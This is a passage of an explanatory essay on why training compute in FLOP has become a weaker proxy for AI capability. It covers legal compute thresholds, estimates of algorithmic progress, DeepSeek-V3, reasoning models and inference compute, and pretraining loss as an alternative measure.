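# Why training compute has become a weaker measure of AI capability

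## Training compute and the case for using it as a measure of capability

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. For most of the past fifteen years, the largest training runs tended to produce the most capable models of their day, so researchers came to use training compute to estimate how capable a model was likely to be. Laws in the European Union, California and New York also use it to decide which models bring extra duties for their developers. The link between training compute and capability has since weakened.

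### What the number counts

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP is a total count of operations and is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has traveled. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centers, would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its maximum speed of 312 trillion operations per second.

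A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model goes through an enormous collection of text, split into tokens (words or fragments of words), and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Post-training covers everything the developer does to the parameters afterward. It includes fine-tuning on smaller sets of chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, people or programs score the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. Each answer the model gives once it is in use takes further computation, called inference. One answer takes a minute fraction of the computation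 used in training, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can eventually use more FLOP for inference than its developer used for training.

For pretraining, a rule of thumb gives the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To make a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how each parameter contributed to the error, and which way to adjust it, takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

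6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A single A100 running at full speed would take nearly 4,000 years to do that much computation. Totals this large are recent. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

A second way to calculate total training compute is to multiply the hours the chips ran by the speed they actually achieved. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for model providers include an annex on training compute, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives two of the Commission's examples. The first is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, for a total of 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the rule of thumb. The second is a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, for a total of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Each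 chip therefore averaged about 490 trillion operations per second, well below its rated peak. The hardware method matters for enforcement because a cloud company that rents out the chips can calculate the total without seeing the model.

Scaling laws are empirical regularities that link training compute to capability. If the model's architecture and training method stay fixed, and its parameters and data grow in the right proportion, pretraining loss (the model's average error in predicting unseen text) falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. A common form of the curve is L = E + a × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to measured runs. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor. A developer can therefore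 fit the curve to small runs and forecast the loss of a larger one.

Loss predicts capability, meaning the ability to do a task that somebody cares about, less reliably than compute predicts loss. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, then scores jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* presents this jump as an example of a capability that emerges suddenly with scale. Skeptics reply that the jump only looks sudden because a test that accepts only exact answers hides gradual improvement. Either way, the smooth curve for loss did not show in advance when the arithmetic would start to work.

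### Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, measured in FLOP, above which a law or policy imposes requirements on a model or its developer. The first to take effect was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to notify the US government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025.

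The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the text current to July 27, 2026, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also impose these duties by designating a model below the threshold if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. The European Commission's guidelines use a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP to help determine whether a model is general-purpose, a status that brings lighter duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, says the rules began to apply on August 2, 2025, with enforcement starting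 on August 2, 2026.

Article 51 also directs the Commission to change the figure when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. By April 2026, experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The 2026 amendments to the Act left the figure at 10^25.

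California and New York chose the higher figure. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a transparency report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also write and follow a public safety framework. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the California definition almost word for word. Governor Hochul signed that version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis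 Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly four times the European threshold but well under half the American one.

The laws also differ from the research literature on which compute to count. A recital of the AI Act (an explanatory passage in its preamble) includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They point out that scaling laws describe pretraining compute, that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to it, and that re-measuring a model each time a downstream company adapts it would be burdensome. Yet they also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. By those figures, their preferred count leaves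 out the stage that improves a model most per FLOP. They say capability tests on the finished model should capture those gains.

### A first filter, and the objection to it

Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk, and each correlation is loose. They argue for using it anyway because of what a regulator can do with the number.

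A developer can calculate training compute from the plan before the run begins, which leaves time for precautions such as guarding the parameters against theft during training. Outsiders can check it without access to the developer's code or data. Cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold exempts universities and startups. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation costs about $7 million for a 10^25 run and about $70 million for a 10^26 run, using rental prices they concede are optimistic. Compute is also harder to game than a benchmark, because a developer who uses less of it to stay under a threshold, with the same methods, gets a weaker model, whereas one can deliberately lower a benchmark score while giving up very little capability.

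Capability tests measure something closer to what regulators care about, but they require a finished model and a good deal of expert time. Heim and Koessler therefore propose that regulators use compute to select which models must be examined, then use the results to decide which safeguards the developer must adopt. They note that European law already treats online platforms this way. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks it creates, though the user count itself is not evidence of harm. California's legislature seems to have reasoned similarly. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model by January 1, 2027 and every year after, and to consider whether developers can apply the test before training, whether it is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute does well on all three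 criteria, while a benchmark score does badly on at least the first.

The best-known opponent of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who published an essay against them in 2024 while leading Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI developer Cohere. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer that draws on her essay, treats the links from compute to capability and from capability to risk as uncertain. Cleaner data, fine-tuning, access to tools and new architectures all raise capability without a matching rise in compute. Risk also depends on where people use a model and how much safety work went into it. A fixed threshold therefore becomes less meaningful as techniques change, and it gives developers an incentive to keep their compute below it.

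The primer lists small models that beat much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B against Falcon 180B, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares parameters, and compute also depends on the amount of training data. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, using roughly 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, while Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, using roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The Llama model therefore had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but about a fifth of its training compute. It still performed better with less compute, which supports a milder version of Hooker's point. The primer also objected that existing models were unlikely to meet the compute thresholds, but Meta released a model well above the European threshold that same month.

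The two camps largely agree on how crude a proxy compute is, but they disagree about how fast it will weaken. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening to be gradual enough for regulators to adjust the threshold or add other measures. Hooker, according to their summary of her essay, thought thresholds might soon be obsolete. The two camps also disagree about cheating, for a related reason. Less compute means a weaker model only while methods stay the same.

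### Three assumptions and two jobs

To get from a FLOP count to a judgment about capability, one has to assume three things:

1. The models under comparison use equally efficient methods.
2. Training settles what a model can do, and nothing after training changes it.
3. The capability comes from the compute of the counted run.

Scaling laws hold methods fixed, so they support comparisons only between models built in the same way. Methods improve every year, and if one developer gets twice as much out of each FLOP as a rival, its run of 10^25 FLOP matches the rival's run of 2 × 10^25. Training compute also excludes the computation a model performs after training, and many models now use a great deal of compute while answering. The total can also leave out compute used to train other models. When a developer trains a small model on text that a larger one wrote, part of the small model's ability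 comes from the larger model's training run, which another company may have carried out. The AI Act's recital on synthetic data can add some of that compute to the total, at least where the developer generated the data itself.

How much a false assumption matters depends on whether people use training compute to rank models by capability or to flag the few, out of thousands, that deserve a closer look. Ranking requires a much more accurate proxy. Post-training gains worth a factor of 5 to 20 can easily reverse the order of two runs of 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which differ by a factor of only 1.5. Very little can reverse the order of runs of 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP, which differ by a factor of ten thousand. Compute ranks Llama 3 8B and Falcon 180B in the wrong order, but this would not cause a flagging error, since both models are below 10^25 FLOP and neither was at the frontier when the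 primer compared them.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay in an AI policy publication, defends thresholds on this ground. It grants that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones, but replies that the frontier models had consistently been those with the most training compute. New dangers would probably appear in those models first, so regulators should have them tested and restrict them only on the basis of the results. The alternative, testing every new model directly, would burden startups most. The argument also depends on misses being worse than false alarms, since a dangerous model below the threshold may get no scrutiny, while a harmless one above it only has to go through some testing. A flagging rule can therefore be acceptable with many false alarms, but only if it has very few misses.

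Ranking models by compute and flagging them with a fixed threshold also fail under different conditions. If every developer's methods doubled in efficiency overnight, compute would rank the new models as well as it ranked the old ones, but a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would miss models as capable as those that needed almost 2 × 10^25 FLOP the day before. If only one developer found the improvement and kept it secret, compute would immediately rank that developer's models too low, while the threshold would miss only the developer's models that fell just below it.

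## Algorithmic progress, effective compute and thresholds that move

How long a fixed threshold stays useful depends on how fast training methods improve. Researchers call this improvement algorithmic progress and measure it by how much less training compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. Despite the name, it also includes improvements in training data.

To compare runs from different years, researchers convert training compute into effective compute:

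effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

The efficiency gain is relative to a reference year or model. If a developer's methods are three times as efficient as those of 2023, a training run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Better methods reduce the compute needed to match existing capabilities (catch-up progress) and also raise what the largest training runs can achieve (frontier progress). The two can advance at different speeds. For example, a developer who is catching up can train a small model on the outputs of the large model that first reached a given level of capability. Anson Ho, in a February 2026 essay for the research institute Epoch AI, points out that this lowers the compute needed for the old level without letting anyone reach a new level with the same compute.

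### How fast the requirement falls

The older standard estimate of algorithmic progress is about threefold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) derived it in *Algorithmic progress in language models* by fitting a statistical model to results from hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The fit related each model's error to its size, training data and date. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed error halved about every eight months, which is a gain of about 2.8 times per year (2^(12/8)). The estimate covers pretraining only.

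A newer figure of sixfold comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Single benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so they combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C. They then assumed that, for a given set of methods, the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

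Here k is how much extra compute helps when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k uses three of Meta's model families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, because the models within each family differ in compute and little else. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, leaving out those trained by imitating another model, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

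The 6× rate depends on a slope fitted to twelve models from one company. Llama 2 alone gives 4× and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference, and their full range is 1× to 50×. The central estimates are consistent with each other, however. Frontier scores rose by about 0.55 points a year. Better methods at constant compute account for about 0.3 of that, and compute growing four- to fivefold a year would add roughly 0.25. By this arithmetic, methods contributed slightly more than half of frontier progress.

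Estimates of catch-up progress alone are much higher. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher (2025) picked capability levels and tracked how much compute successive models used to reach them, finding gains of 16× to 60× a year. The usual objection is that a few inefficient models drive the result. xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used a lot of compute for what they could do, so almost any competent successor makes progress look fast. In an extreme case from Ho's essay, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that fivefold gain would become 5^12, or about 244 million, but the comparison mostly reflects the gap between the two companies that summer.

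The choice of rate makes a large difference to a regulator. The table starts from a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP.

| Annual efficiency gain | FLOP needed two years later | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6× | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16× | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |

Ho reviewed all of these estimates in his essay, including his own, and found central values and error bars stretching from 1.1× to 300× a year. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so the datasets are small. His 2024 model also treated every company's methods as equally good at any given date, the same assumption that makes raw FLOP comparisons unreliable. Parker Whitfill has argued that, after correcting for this, progress could be as much as nine times slower than Ho's paper estimated. On the other hand, none of the estimates fully captures improvements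 in post-training, which would raise them. Ho's best guess, with post-training included, is around 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×, and he adds that the guess might change from one day to the next. Progress of several-fold a year seems safe to assume, but any more precise figure is hard to defend.

### Gains that depend on scale

Anyone who uses an annual multiplier also assumes that a better method helps small and large training runs equally. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design multiplies effective compute by 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP but by 4 at 10^25 FLOP.

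Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this effect experimentally. They tried to identify the inventions behind an earlier estimate that pretraining became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, they swapped individual components for older versions and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes improved efficiency by less than 2×, and together they improved it by less than 10×. The gains also overlapped. One combination improved efficiency by 7.9×, compared with the 21.7× expected from multiplying the separate gains.

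Next, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the older design they replaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By extending the curves to the compute levels of 2023 and adding estimates from other research, they could account for a gain of 3,360×. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to Transformers and a later correction to the balance between parameters and training data.

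If they are right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions came from running a couple of old ones at ever larger scale. The multiplier then depends on the size of the run and on the older method chosen for comparison, so no single number converts this year's FLOP into last year's. Developers with large budgets also gain more from the same idea than those with small budgets. The weak point is the extrapolation. Ho notes that the experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusion concerns runs of 10^23, and the way gains depend on scale may change between the two.

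Ho gives at least as much weight to training data. Efficiency gains of 10× a year would amount to a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, yet the two designs are not that different. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and to text that other models wrote for particular tasks. Ho is not sure that data and scale together explain a millionfold gain either. But better data can explain recent gains in capability that came without much growth in training compute.

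### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is also the best-known case of a highly capable model built with comparatively little compute. The company DeepSeek released it in December 2024 with a *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* that gives the numbers needed to check the total. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters go into the formula:

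6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the European threshold and less than a tenth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after the Llama model and beat it on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report.

DeepSeek also reported 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, 2.664 million of them for pretraining. Dividing the FLOP total by the pretraining hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of the H800's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. That fraction is typical, so the chip-hours are consistent with the FLOP total.

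The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million is the chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. According to DeepSeek's report, the figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying a cluster, because it covers only the rental of chips for one run. Even so, $5.6 million was not especially cheap for the amount of computation. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic prices, a run three times as large would cost about $7 million. DeepSeek saved money mainly by needing fewer operations.

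DeepSeek did this mainly with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer holds many small sub-networks and sends each token to only a few of them. A conventional model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as many operations per token. The real gain is much smaller, because a conventional model of that size would also be more capable. Gundlach and colleagues use a figure of about 2× from earlier research. DeepSeek also trained the model to predict the next two tokens instead of one, so it learned more from the same text.

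Other choices saved chip time without lowering the FLOP count. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process faster than 16-bit ones, and scheduled the work so that chips could compute while data moved between them. Estimates of algorithmic progress tend to miss this kind of engineering. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that keeping ever faster chips busy takes constant invention, yet from the outside it looks like zero algorithmic progress and a lot of compute growth.

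### What Anthropic disclosed

DeepSeek was catching up with existing models, but evidence about the frontier itself came in December 2026 from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 FLOP in training. He added that outside estimates had typically been too high. In his view, algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities.

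The figure includes post-training, according to a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reported on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). California's law also counts post-training, so these models fall below its threshold as the law measures compute. The threshold therefore misses some of the models it was meant to flag, which is a more serious failure than ranking two models in the wrong order. Defenders of thresholds had relied on the most capable models also being the ones with the most training compute.

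"Most" allows exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the statement was consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic had also expected to scale up faster than this. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger.

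This does not mean that Anthropic needs less compute overall. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of a company's compute serves customers, and much of the rest goes into experiments. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. In this model, doubling the compute for experiments, with the same staff, speeds up progress by 37%. The experiments make the final training run more efficient, but their FLOP are not counted in that run's total.

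### Moving the threshold

The main counterargument is that greater efficiency also helps the leading developers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of capability. The performance effect is that developers who already have the most compute get more capability from it. The largest developers should therefore usually discover a dangerous capability first, which gives governments some time before it spreads. A regulator can keep examining the largest training runs and move the threshold as methods improve.

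That time may be short. CNAS, a Washington think tank, projected that better algorithms and hardware would together cut the cost of training a model to a given level about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. The reply also works best when the leading developers have similar methods. If one of them is well ahead on efficiency, as Anthropic believes it is, a dangerous capability could first appear in a run that is not among the largest.

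Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for rules that start at a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply them only to companies that earn more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report of McCandlish's comments, says he expects the change may affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company thinks its training is more efficient. That makes the proposal more credible, since it would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation.

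At the rates in the table, however, a tenfold cut makes up for only 10 to 25 months of progress. DeepSeek-V3 would still fall below the new threshold two years after its release. At 6× a year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023 would take less than 5 × 10^22 three years later. That is below the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission uses to help identify general-purpose models, although scale-dependent gains are a reason to doubt that the rate holds at such low compute.

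Growth in compute, by contrast, is a reason to raise thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to cope with large numbers of models or raise their thresholds over time. Anthropic's revenue and spending tests would reduce the number of models covered by exempting smaller developers, but the access effect puts older dangerous capabilities within those developers' reach.

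A relative threshold also keeps the list short, by covering only models within some factor of the largest training run so far. With a factor of ten, Kumar and Manning expected it to capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. Regulators would have to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret. A relative threshold rises with the frontier, which makes sense if regulators are worried about capabilities that nobody has seen before. If they are worried about a particular capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, the threshold should fall each year because the compute needed for that capability does.

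Effective compute would seem to solve this because it adjusts for better methods, and AI companies have tried it in their safety policies. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute, and Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full assessment of models at four times the effective compute of the last one assessed. Some of the emphasis has since moved to capability itself. OpenAI's 2025 revision ties testing to planned releases and to substantial increases in capability. Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 has a trigger based on the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes this trigger as met when capabilities advance twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the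 research, and AI is a plausible cause.

Effective compute would be difficult to enforce as a legal threshold. An outsider can check chip-hours, but only the developer can run the experiments that show how efficient its methods are, and the results depend on the scale and the reference model. At the two ends of Ho's 80% range, 2× and 50× a year, a run of 10^25 FLOP two years after the reference date would have an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 or 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP. A company and its regulator could therefore disagree in good faith by a factor of about 600.

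A regulator could still revise a plain FLOP threshold every year, using rough estimates of progress and erring on the low side. In a 2025 essay published by Epoch AI with a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Somala, Ho and Krier accept that periodic updates could deal with algorithmic progress if more efficient pretraining were the only change. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute. Developers have since added other ways of using compute, and researchers understand their effects on capability much less well. Somala, Ho and Krier therefore think that revising the threshold alone is unlikely to be enough.

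## Reasoning models, inference compute and measures taken from the model itself

The most important of these additions is reasoning. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The approach came to wide attention on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1's accuracy rose steadily with the amount of reinforcement learning in its training and with the time it spent thinking about each question. Training compute is therefore an incomplete measure of what o1 can do, because its scores also depended on how much computation OpenAI let it use while answering.

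### Where the extra compute goes

Reasoning models use extra compute in three places. The first is reasoning training, the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to use its chain of thought well. Most legal definitions count this as training compute because it is part of post-training. The second is inference to answer users' questions, which training totals exclude. The third is inference during training, when the model writes out attempts to be scored.

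Reasoning training seems to add far more capability per FLOP than pretraining does. In their essay for Epoch AI, Somala, Ho and Krier compare o1 at a high thinking setting with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. The additional training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, though both this figure and the assumption that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o are guesses. If both are right, the two models fall on the same side of almost any compute threshold.

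Using the same compute for more pretraining would have achieved very little. With the slope that Ho and colleagues fitted to Meta's models, 10% more compute raises the capability score by 0.168 × ln(1.1), or about 0.016, which is as much as frontier models were gaining every eleven days.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a better-documented case because its base model, DeepSeek-V3, is public. Over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, its score on AIME 2024, a math competition for strong high school students, rose from 10% to 71%. Epoch AI estimates that those steps used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining. That would bring the total for both stages to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the European threshold.

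Writing attempts during training can take more compute than learning from them. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and learning from one takes about 6. Suppose a model writes ten attempts of similar length and the developer trains it only on the best one. For every token in that attempt, the model uses 20 operations per parameter on writing and 6 on learning, so counting only the learning step misses about three-quarters of the compute. California's definition covers reinforcement learning, which on a natural reading includes the discarded attempts. Epoch AI's essay points out that current rules leave out reward models, the separate models that developers train to score attempts.

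Heim and Koessler's preference for counting only pretraining made sense when fine-tuning added about 1% to the compute total. By 2025, according to Epoch AI, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that pace, it would grow from a tenth of pretraining compute to equal it within five months. After that, it could not grow much faster than a company's total compute, so developers should be able to get large gains from a very small addition to the FLOP count for only a fairly short time. A count that includes post-training would then capture most of the compute again, but not the larger capability gain per FLOP.

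### Trading training for inference

A developer can sometimes get the same performance from less training and more inference. How far this works depends heavily on the task and the model. OpenAI tested GPT-4o and o1 with a single answer to each question and with a majority vote among 64 answers.

| Test | GPT-4o, one answer | GPT-4o, 64 votes | o1, one answer | o1, 64 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
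| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 13.4% | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 56.1% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

With 64 times as much inference compute, GPT-4o closed only about a fifth of the gap to o1's single-answer score on GPQA Diamond, and even less on AIME. The table does not isolate the effect of training, since one answer from o1 already includes a long chain of thought. But it suggests that a model without reasoning training gains little from extra compute, at least when that compute is used for repeated attempts.

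Even for o1, voting added nine points on AIME and less than one on GPQA Diamond. Voting stops helping when a model makes the same mistake most of the time. Further attempts help only if something can pick out the good ones. When OpenAI used a trained scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers, o1 reached 93% on AIME. A version of o1 with extra programming training scored 213 points on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics problems with the permitted 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold, because the contest's grader identifies any correct program submitted.

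High spending on inference may reflect longer tasks rather than inference replacing training. The forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* predicts that a model's costs will at first rise in proportion to the length of the task, as a human worker's do. Beyond some length, which is greater for more capable models, performance levels off and each improvement takes more and more compute. On this view, better training lets a model make good use of inference on longer tasks.

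The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the effect on regulation depends on whether companies use the additional inference in deployment or in training. If they use it in deployment, advanced capabilities stay expensive to use. Stolen parameters are then worth less to a thief without a data center, and the first systems to match human workers may cost too much to spread quickly. Thresholds based on training compute would leave out much of what makes such systems capable. If companies use it in training, they can have a model reason at length, train it to reach the same conclusions with less thinking, and repeat the process. The company then pays for the extra inference once, during training, and the resulting model may be cheap to run. This progress could be fast and hard for outsiders to notice.

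The usual reply is that neither route works without a strong base model, which is the model produced by pretraining. Somala, Ho and Krier accept this, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and that post-training helps it use that knowledge. A regulator who watches for large pretraining runs would therefore still find many of the models that could become dangerous. This supports using compute as a first filter, but not as an estimate of what a model can do after another year of reinforcement learning on the same base.

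### Pretraining loss as a shared limit

A regulator or a group of companies could measure a model itself instead of what went into it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist reported the pretraining loss of the company's base models back to GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026).

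To calculate the loss, a tester gives the model text it has not seen, records the probability it assigned to each token that came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each, and averages the results. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 90% gives 0.11. GPT-4o's average loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the correct token. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.761, which corresponds to about 47%.

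OpenAI uses its own code as the test text. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on how that model was made, quotes an OpenAI team member explaining that the code has never been public, so a model can't score well by having memorized it.

A model's loss reflects algorithmic progress that its training FLOP doesn't measure. In the scaling law L = E + a × C^(−b), where L is loss and C is training compute, a better architecture or cleaner data changes the constants and lowers the loss even if C stays the same. Kaplan agrees that loss is now a much better guide to capability than total training compute. He thinks a developer could keep up with the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run.

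Pachocki proposes that companies adopt "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a specific milestone. A company can measure loss before reinforcement learning starts, and loss keeps falling long after models have reached the top score on a benchmark. Companies might also use it to anticipate abilities that nobody has written a test for. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the post, lists the abilities Pachocki associates with each level. Fluent conversation came at about 0.99 and effective chains of thought at about 0.91. Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8, and solutions to long-open mathematical problems at around 0.76. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they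 will be.

All of these matches were made after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A loss limit of 0.70 would therefore stop developers at an unfamiliar level, and nobody would know whether the danger starts there, earlier or much later. Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows the floor, E, below which loss can't fall. Near that floor, a tiny drop in loss could bring a large gain in ability.

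### Testing loss against capability

To check how well loss tracks capability, one needs a separate measure of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew out of the method that Ho and colleagues used to combine benchmarks. It relies on item response theory, a statistical technique that testing bodies use to compare people who sat different exams. In its standard form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

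score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

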